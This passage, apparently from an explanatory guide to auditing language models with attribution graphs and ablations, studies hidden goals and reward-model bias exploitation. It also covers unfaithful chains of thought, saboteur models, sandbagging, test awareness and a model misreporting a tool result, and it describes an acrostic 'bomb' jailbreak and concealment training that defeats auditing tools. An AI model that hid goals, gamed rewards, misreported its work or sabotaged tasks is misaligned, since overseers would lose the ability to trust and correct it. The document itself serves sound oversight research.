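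Some of this repair needs no backup component. Before the model chooses a word, it divides its internal activity by the overall size of that activity. Suppose one part writes 3 and another writes 4, at right angles to each other, and both count toward "Austin". The overall size is 5, so "Austin" scores 7/5, or 1.4. Without the first part, the size is 4 and the score is 4/4, or 1.0. The score falls by 0.4 instead of the expected 0.6, because dividing by a smaller size raises the second part's contribution from 0.8 to 1.0.

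A cell takes minutes or generations to compensate for a lost part, whereas a model does it within a single pass. Researchers can limit this effect by measuring the features just after the removed one, before later layers react. They can also freeze attention, which prevents heads from shifting their attention to make up for the loss. Freezing isolates the path that the graph describes, but it exaggerates how much the model depends on that path. Running the experiment with and without frozen attention gives a rough idea of how much of the loss the heads can compensate for.

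Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive components might weaken an intervention's effect in this way. They also argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could work without it. If a model normally reaches "Austin" through "Texas" but has a memorized shortcut as a backup, a graph with the Texas step is correct, even though removing that step doesn't change the answer.

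### What to put in the empty place

Deleting a gene removes it, but switching off a feature requires choosing a value to replace its activity. Researchers may use zero, the feature's average, or its value on a different prompt, and the choice can reverse the result.

In an invented example, a "U.S. state" feature has an activity of 6 on the Dallas prompt, 6 on a similar prompt about Oakland, and 0.5 on average over all text. Setting the feature to zero or to its average removes nearly all of its activity, and the model's answer may well change. Replacing its value with the one from the Oakland prompt changes nothing. Both results are correct. The model may need the feature to name any state capital, but the feature doesn't help it distinguish Texas from California.

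The choice of ablation method also affects scores for whole circuits. Suppose the full model scores 10 on a task. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit scores 6, and with everything in the model set to zero, the model scores 0. The faithfulness formula from MIB then gives 0.60. With averages instead of zeros, the circuit might score 9 and the fully ablated model 2, so faithfulness would be (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 0.88. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that published faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of this kind. A score is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the ablation method, and scores from different methods shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

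### Different circuits with the same results

Even a perfect set of experiments may fit more than one explanation. Suppose two features, A and B, together add 4 to the score of an answer. The table shows how much of the 4 disappears under four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
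| A acts only through B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are required | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the single ablations would suggest that neither feature matters, but the double ablation shows otherwise. Biologists often summarize such results by subtracting the sum of the two single effects from the double effect. This gives 4 for the backup arrangement, 0 for independent contributions and −4 for the last two.

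The last two rows are identical, so no combination of these ablations can distinguish the chain from the case where both A and B are required. A researcher can separate them by looking at B while A is off. In the chain, B switches off too, but if both are required, B may stay active. Another option is to remove A and switch B back on by hand, which restores the answer only in the chain.

The first row also shows why more than one circuit can reproduce the model's behavior. Either A or B alone is enough to produce the answer, so two researchers could each publish a small, perfectly faithful circuit with no features in common. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on simple logical functions, and found many different circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly. In a large model, far more circuits could reproduce the output while misrepresenting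 the mechanism.

### Large effects in the wrong places

Ablation can also produce too many positive results, as it did in yeast. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off 120 features of Geneformer, the model trained on gene activity, and recorded which later features changed. This produced 52,116 edges, which reached almost a third of the model's features. One feature affected more than 8,000 others. Unlike the responses in yeast, the effects faded slowly, and many features in the first layer still had measurable effects 17 layers later.

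When a single ablation changes so much, a change in one target is weak evidence for a particular edge. As in the Gln3 example, it is more useful to compare the response rate of features that the graph connects to the source with the rate among similar features that it doesn't connect.

Kendiukhov also checked the model's predictions against real experiments that had weakened individual genes. The model predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The ablations tested the model itself but revealed little about gene regulation in cells.

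The signs in these results are also easy to misread. Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory if switching off the source makes the target fall, and 80 percent of the edges fit that definition. A biologist would call this activation, because the target evidently needed the source.

### A protocol for ablations

The auditor should begin by writing down the prediction, including what would count as a failure. For the Dallas prompt, the prediction might be that suppressing "Texas" lowers the "say Austin" features by at least a third and changes the "say a capital" features by less than 5 percent. Predicting what will barely change is as important as predicting what will fall. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the player features or the "sport" features in the Michael Jordan graph, the other group changed less than the answer did, which supports the claim that the two groups form separate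 paths.

The written prediction should also specify the layers, the replacement value and the strength of the intervention, and mark which predicted effects follow from direct edges. Those effects are still worth measuring because they show whether the intervention worked, but they don't count as evidence for the graph.

Random features are too weak as controls, because in Birardi and Paulo's experiments with state capitals they never produced the intended answer. A better control is active at the same layer and position and writes a vector of about the same size, but has little predicted influence on the outcome. With 20 such controls, the candidate would have the largest effect by chance only about 1 time in 21. The auditor should also run the intervention on a few unrelated prompts to see whether it damages the model in general.

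In a study of image generation, Mazur and colleagues compared changing features chosen from their graph with changing the same number of features that were merely active at the same time. Changing the graph's features corrected the generator's tendency to give objects their usual color, and it destroyed the object less often. People judged the images using labels fixed in advance, without knowing which intervention had produced each image. The researchers also kept graphs that suggested a testable idea, whether or not the intervention later worked. An auditor who has to judge whether a model's answer became "more evasive" needs the same precautions.

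After the single ablations, the auditor should test pairs, which takes much less work than in biology. A computer can test all 1,485 pairs in a pruned graph with 55 nodes, but a graph with 550 nodes has about 151,000. For larger graphs, it makes sense to start with features that have similar effects on the output, as Gitter and colleagues started with similar genes. Some backups may be inactive until something else fails, in which case they won't be in the graph. To find them, the auditor can look for features that switch on after the first ablation and remove those as well.

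Finally, the auditor should reduce each feature in steps instead of only switching it off. In the invented Dallas example, "Texas" has a threshold of 3 and receives 0.5 from sources other than "Dallas". If each unit of "Texas" adds 0.6 to the score of "Austin", the graph implies the following:

| Activity of "Dallas" | Activity of "Texas" | Contribution of "Texas" to "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
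| 75% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The contribution should shrink slowly and then vanish when "Dallas" falls below about 63 percent of its normal activity. If the score of "Austin" in the original model instead declines smoothly to zero, "Texas" may well be involved, but the sudden switch comes from the transcoder. If the score hardly changes until "Dallas" reaches −5 times its normal activity, this path is probably less important than the graph indicates. Results from negative settings should go in a separate table, because no ordinary prompt gives a feature negative activity.

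## Using the graph to audit a model's goals and reasoning

A good ablation can show that a feature influenced an answer, but an auditor usually wants to claim more, such as that the model was pursuing a goal or gave a false explanation of its answer. Attribution graphs have supported both kinds of claim in a few published cases, but in most of those cases the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

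### A model with a planted goal

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a model that does this. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, the training data included accounts of a fictional study listing reward models' biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the listed biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. This behavior, rather than anything in a graph, is the best evidence that the model had learned something like a goal and not just a set of separate habits.

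Lindsey and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one feature that represents the biases in the fictional study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the study or its biases. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without that formatting, the same texts activated it only once. The transcoder's training data contained no conversations, so it can't have learned this link from them.

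Ignoring features that are active on every prompt in a family, as suggested earlier, would have removed this feature from every graph of a conversation.

The graphs for three biased responses all included features related to the biases, and suppressing these features changed the responses:

| Response | Did training reward it directly? | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
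| Adding a rhyme about the task after a poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Urging the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the graph for the soup answer, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. Features for herbs and other recipe topics promoted the word more strongly, and did so independently of the bias features. Training had apparently created both the goal and a habit of mentioning chocolate. Pushing the bias features below zero still changed the answer, so an auditor who had only that experiment might have attributed the whole answer to the goal.

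Lindsey and colleagues knew what the goal was and which documents had described it, which made the right feature much easier to recognize. The case shows that graphs can trace how a known goal affects a model's answers, but finding an unknown goal among 10 million features is harder.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

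In the third example, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. Haiku reported a cosine of 0.8, which it would next multiply by 5. The graph showed a path from the user's "4" and the "5" to 0.8, so Haiku had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features along this path made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On the square root problem, suggesting wrong answers did not change the final result.

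Anyone with chat access could have shown that the answer depended on the hint by testing different suggestions. The graph also shows that Haiku used the hint by working backwards through the multiplication. It doesn't show why Haiku used the hint at all, because that probably depends on attention. The calculator example is weaker evidence because it relies on not seeing a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku may have done some computation they couldn't see. They also had a clear guess about each prompt beforehand, which an auditor often won't have.

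### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a hidden behavior in a model, and other people try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the goal planted in a model that exploits reward-model biases. But a team can't play again once it has learned the answer, so games with human players are hard to repeat.

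Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each behavior (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to confess, making four versions per behavior. The agent investigates a model using one added tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right.

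With chat access alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the target model's internal activity. A helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that used internal activity were less effective. On models trained on documents and with the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

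None of these tools was an attribution graph, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether graphs help. The most similar tool was a list of sparse autoencoder features, which gave little benefit on average. On a model secretly biased against AI regulation, the list raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two of the text-only tools reached 15. For another model, which cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the list included features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent saw these features but still asked generic coding questions. An agent could also fail to use the crucial node in a graph.

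Every model in this benchmark has something to find, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the scores don't measure false alarms. By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor two harmless versions of Claude along with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher had two hours to examine the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly.

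On its own, the agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost them when it averaged scores and wrote an overall summary, because all five models often behaved erratically. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This audit didn't use attribution graphs either, but a report that averages results over hundreds of graphs could lose a rare piece of evidence in the same way. The saboteurs were also easy targets, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

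When an auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, comparing the two versions may be more direct than examining one alone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two methods. One isolates the main direction in which training changed the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two models' outputs.

### Spotting faulty reasoning from graph statistics

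Reading graphs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to train programs to recognize graphs of bad reasoning. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each step in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They pruned each graph and summarized it with measurements such as how many features were active, how strong their influence was and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

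They compared it with ten methods that use only the model's output probabilities or its raw internal activity. The table shows the best of the ten for each measure. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, graphs | False alarms at 95% detection, best other method | False alarms at 95% detection, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 88% | 79% |
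| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 63% | 37% |
| School math word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 86% | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. But catching 95 percent of the errors in word problems would mean also flagging 80 percent of the correct steps. On the logic task, where only 0.2 percent of steps were wrong, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors in 10,000 steps and also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

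The graph's wiring contributed least to the classifier's performance. Removing the statistics on how the nodes connect lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those on activity and influence lowered it to 0.88. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. It scored 0.57 on word problems after training on arithmetic, and 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing, after training on word problems. Training on all three tasks together solved most of this problem, but an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of bad reasoning has no examples of it to train on.

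Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to repair an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two repairs are promising, but Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computing to be a practical checker.

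A correct step can still be unfaithful, as when a model reaches a true answer by copying a hint and then invents a derivation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. To save computing, their method traces only a few tokens in each sentence of the reasoning, where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. A neural network compresses each sentence's attribution graph into a short list of numbers. The method makes a second list from the model's ordinary activity on the same sentence, then measures how poorly the two sequences of lists match across the whole explanation.

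On logic questions, this detector was right 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for the best alternative. Its lead on these questions was much smaller by F1 score, at 60.8 against 59.4 for a language model that only read the explanation. On questions about common misconceptions, the detector was right 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the best alternative, Zhao and colleagues' classifier. That classifier ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, while the detector used about half as much memory.

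These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. On the misconceptions dataset, the accuracies of all ten methods that don't use circuits are multiples of 1/90, such as 61/90, but the circuit methods' scores of 68.0 and 78.0 percent are not, so the circuit methods may have been tested on a different set of explanations. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which scores belong to the math dataset and which to the biology dataset.

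A more basic problem is that people labeled explanations unfaithful by looking for visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. These labels trained the detector to give those explanations a larger mismatch. A high score therefore means the detector matches the judgments of human readers, who couldn't see the computation either. The experiment with suggested cosine answers points to a better source of labels. If changing a hint changes an answer and the explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out a real cause, whether or not it looks suspicious.

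### Five real cases in a thousand

Suppose an auditor uses a detector to screen 1,000 graphs, five of which involve a hidden goal. The detector catches 80 percent of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others, making it far better than the detectors above. It flags 4 of the 5 real cases and about 50 of the other 995 graphs, so only about 7 percent of its flags are real. If checking a flagged graph by hand takes one to two hours, the auditor will spend about 54 to 108 hours confirming four cases and will still miss the fifth.

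For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4 percent. Alternatively, a second test on the flagged graphs, equally accurate and with mistakes unrelated to those of the first, would leave about 3 real cases and 2 or 3 false ones. But if both tests use the same transcoder and the same labels, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it flags 80 percent of the false alarms again, the share of real cases stays at 7 percent. An intervention on the original model, or a graph of its neurons, is therefore a better second test than another score calculated from the same graph.

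The number of flags is almost no help in determining whether the model has a hidden goal. A model with no hidden goal would produce about 50 flags in 1,000 graphs, with a standard deviation of about 7, and this model produces about 54. As with the saboteurs at Anthropic, the evidence is in a few individual cases, which somebody has to read.

### Graphs in developers' reports

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 used attribution graphs on a few conversations that other methods had already singled out. In one, the correct answer to a math problem was 491, but a tool returned 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model had misreported the result on purpose.

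The graph suggested a more innocent explanation for the number. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it wrote its response, this earlier result influenced the output more than the 492 from the tool. The clearest deception features became active only after the model had written 491. They can't have caused it, because information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. But they suggest, as Anthropic also concludes, that the model then registered its report as false.

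This example shows how a graph can prevent a hasty accusation. A list of active features alone would have supported the theory of a deliberate lie, but the graph also showed when those features became active and what they affected. It explains only where 491 came from, not why the model attributed the number to the tool instead of pointing out the mistake.

Other cards describe internal evidence in stronger terms. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's aims, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Such analyses can show that the model represents an action as forbidden while taking it. Many readers may take "aware" to mean more than that, so it would be more careful to state what the researchers measured.

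Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in a graph. The card also states that the company's monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance. That wording is appropriately narrow because it reports only what the monitoring found and doesn't rule out sandbagging.

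### Where biology is a poor guide

In some ways, an auditor's job is much easier than a biologist's. A biologist can't run the same cell twice, so a knockout experiment has to compare different cells, which adds noise. An auditor can feed a suspicious conversation from real use back into the model and get the same internal activity, apart from rounding differences. The auditor can then change any feature at any layer and run the text again. Replaying real conversations also reduces the need for artificial tests.

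Bacteria may behave differently in a flask than in a gut because the conditions differ, but a model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the Opus 4.6 card, found that the model mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier models. Yet when the testers asked whether a conversation was a test, it recognized 45.5 percent of the tests, while the earlier models recognized 15 percent or less. The institute found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks, but warned that a model might sabotage very rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Another tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

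An auditor can look for features that represent being tested and suppress them, as Anthropic did when it reran some of its audits. This is a useful check that biologists have never needed, but like other strong interventions, it may put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

Unlike cells, models can also be trained to hide what an investigator is looking for. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, average success across tools fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had planted the behavior and trained the model not to confess. A tool's success on one kind of planted goal is therefore a poor estimate of its success on a goal that arose some other way.

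The biggest difference is that auditors often need to show that something is absent. A biologist who misses an edge has missed a discovery, but the edge an auditor misses may be the one that matters. Suppose a hidden goal affects a share p of conversations, and a graph reveals it with probability d when it is there. The chance that n random conversations all look clean is

(1 − p · d)ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 3/(n · d). With 1,000 clean conversations and a detection rate of 80 percent, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the goal affects less than about 0.4 percent of conversations. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost 4,000 affected conversations daily. If the detection rate were only a quarter, like the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, the limit would rise to 1.2 percent.

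Even these limits depend on the conversations being a random sample of future use. A goal that becomes active only during an election, or only when the model controls a company's servers, might not appear in any of them. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present methods found no problems, this would provide only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

Showing that something was missing on a single prompt is more feasible, because the auditor can add it and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a request that spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply before refusing. According to the graphs, it had assembled the word letter by letter without recognizing it beforehand. The researchers suspected that it began to comply because it hadn't yet connected the word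 with the request to make one. When they switched on a "make a bomb" feature right after Haiku wrote the word, at ten times the level it reached later in the response, Haiku could refuse immediately. Switching on more general features for the word "bomb" never raised the chance of refusal above 6 percent. This experiment is much better evidence of a missing step than a graph without the relevant node.

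### Wording a finding

Consider again the invented shopping assistant that may favor Acme. The auditor suspects that the model recommended an Acme vacuum cleaner because of a hidden goal. "Because" requires an experiment on the original model. "Goal" requires evidence that the model favors Acme in new situations and by new means. "Hidden" requires evidence that the model leaves this out when it explains itself. The table shows what the auditor could defensibly write as results come in, assuming that each check succeeds:

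| Result | Wording it allows |
|---|---|
| "Acme's profits" is active on the prompt | "A feature that usually responds to text about Acme's profits was active when the model recommended the vacuum cleaner." |
| It has a strong path to the answer in a pruned graph with a completeness of 0.70 | "The feature contributed to the answer in our approximation of the model, which leaves about 30 percent of the inputs unexplained." |
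| The path appears in 9 of 10 rewordings, with 4 of 5 transcoder seeds and in a graph of neurons | "This result doesn't depend on one wording or one transcoder." |
| Its influence is 0.12 on biased recommendations and 0.01 on justified ones | "The feature contributes mainly when Acme's product is not the best choice." |
| Suppressing it in the original model cuts biased recommendations from 70 to 30 percent, and none of 20 similar features changes them by more than 5 points | "The feature is one cause of the biased recommendations on these prompts." |
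| The model also plays down competitors' strengths, and starts favoring another brand when told that Acme has bought it | "The model behaves as if it had a goal of benefiting Acme, and this feature is part of the mechanism." |
| Its explanations never mention Acme's interests, and it denies favoring Acme when asked | "The model does not disclose this." |

The fifth row reads "one cause" because 30 percent of the recommendations are still biased without the feature. Some of these may come from a habit of saying "Acme", like the chocolate in the soup. The test with the newly acquired brand helps to detect such a habit, since a habit tied to the word "Acme" wouldn't extend to a different name. Marks and colleagues' model passed a similar test by exploiting new biases it had learned about only from the prompt.

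No row includes the claim that the model "calculates what would benefit Acme", because a graph can't support it on its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. An auditor who has established that the feature matters still doesn't know how the model uses it to choose between products.

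When a check fails, the auditor should report the failure and revise the wording of the claim. If the path appears with only 1 of 5 seeds and not in the graph of neurons, the auditor shouldn't name the feature as part of the mechanism, although the biased recommendations may be real. If suppressing the feature changes nothing, the auditor can report that the feature was active, that the experiment found no effect, and that a backup may have taken over. If the model favors Acme's vacuum cleaners but nothing else, the auditor should call this a bias toward Acme's vacuum cleaners rather than a goal.

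The auditor may also want to say that the model has no other hidden goals. After screening 1,000 random conversations and following up every flag, the auditor could defend this version: "We found no other hidden goal, but we could have missed one that affects fewer than about 4 in 1,000 conversations or appears only in situations we did not sample. The figure of 4 in 1,000 assumes that our method detects 80 percent of cases, a rate we have checked only on goals we planted ourselves."
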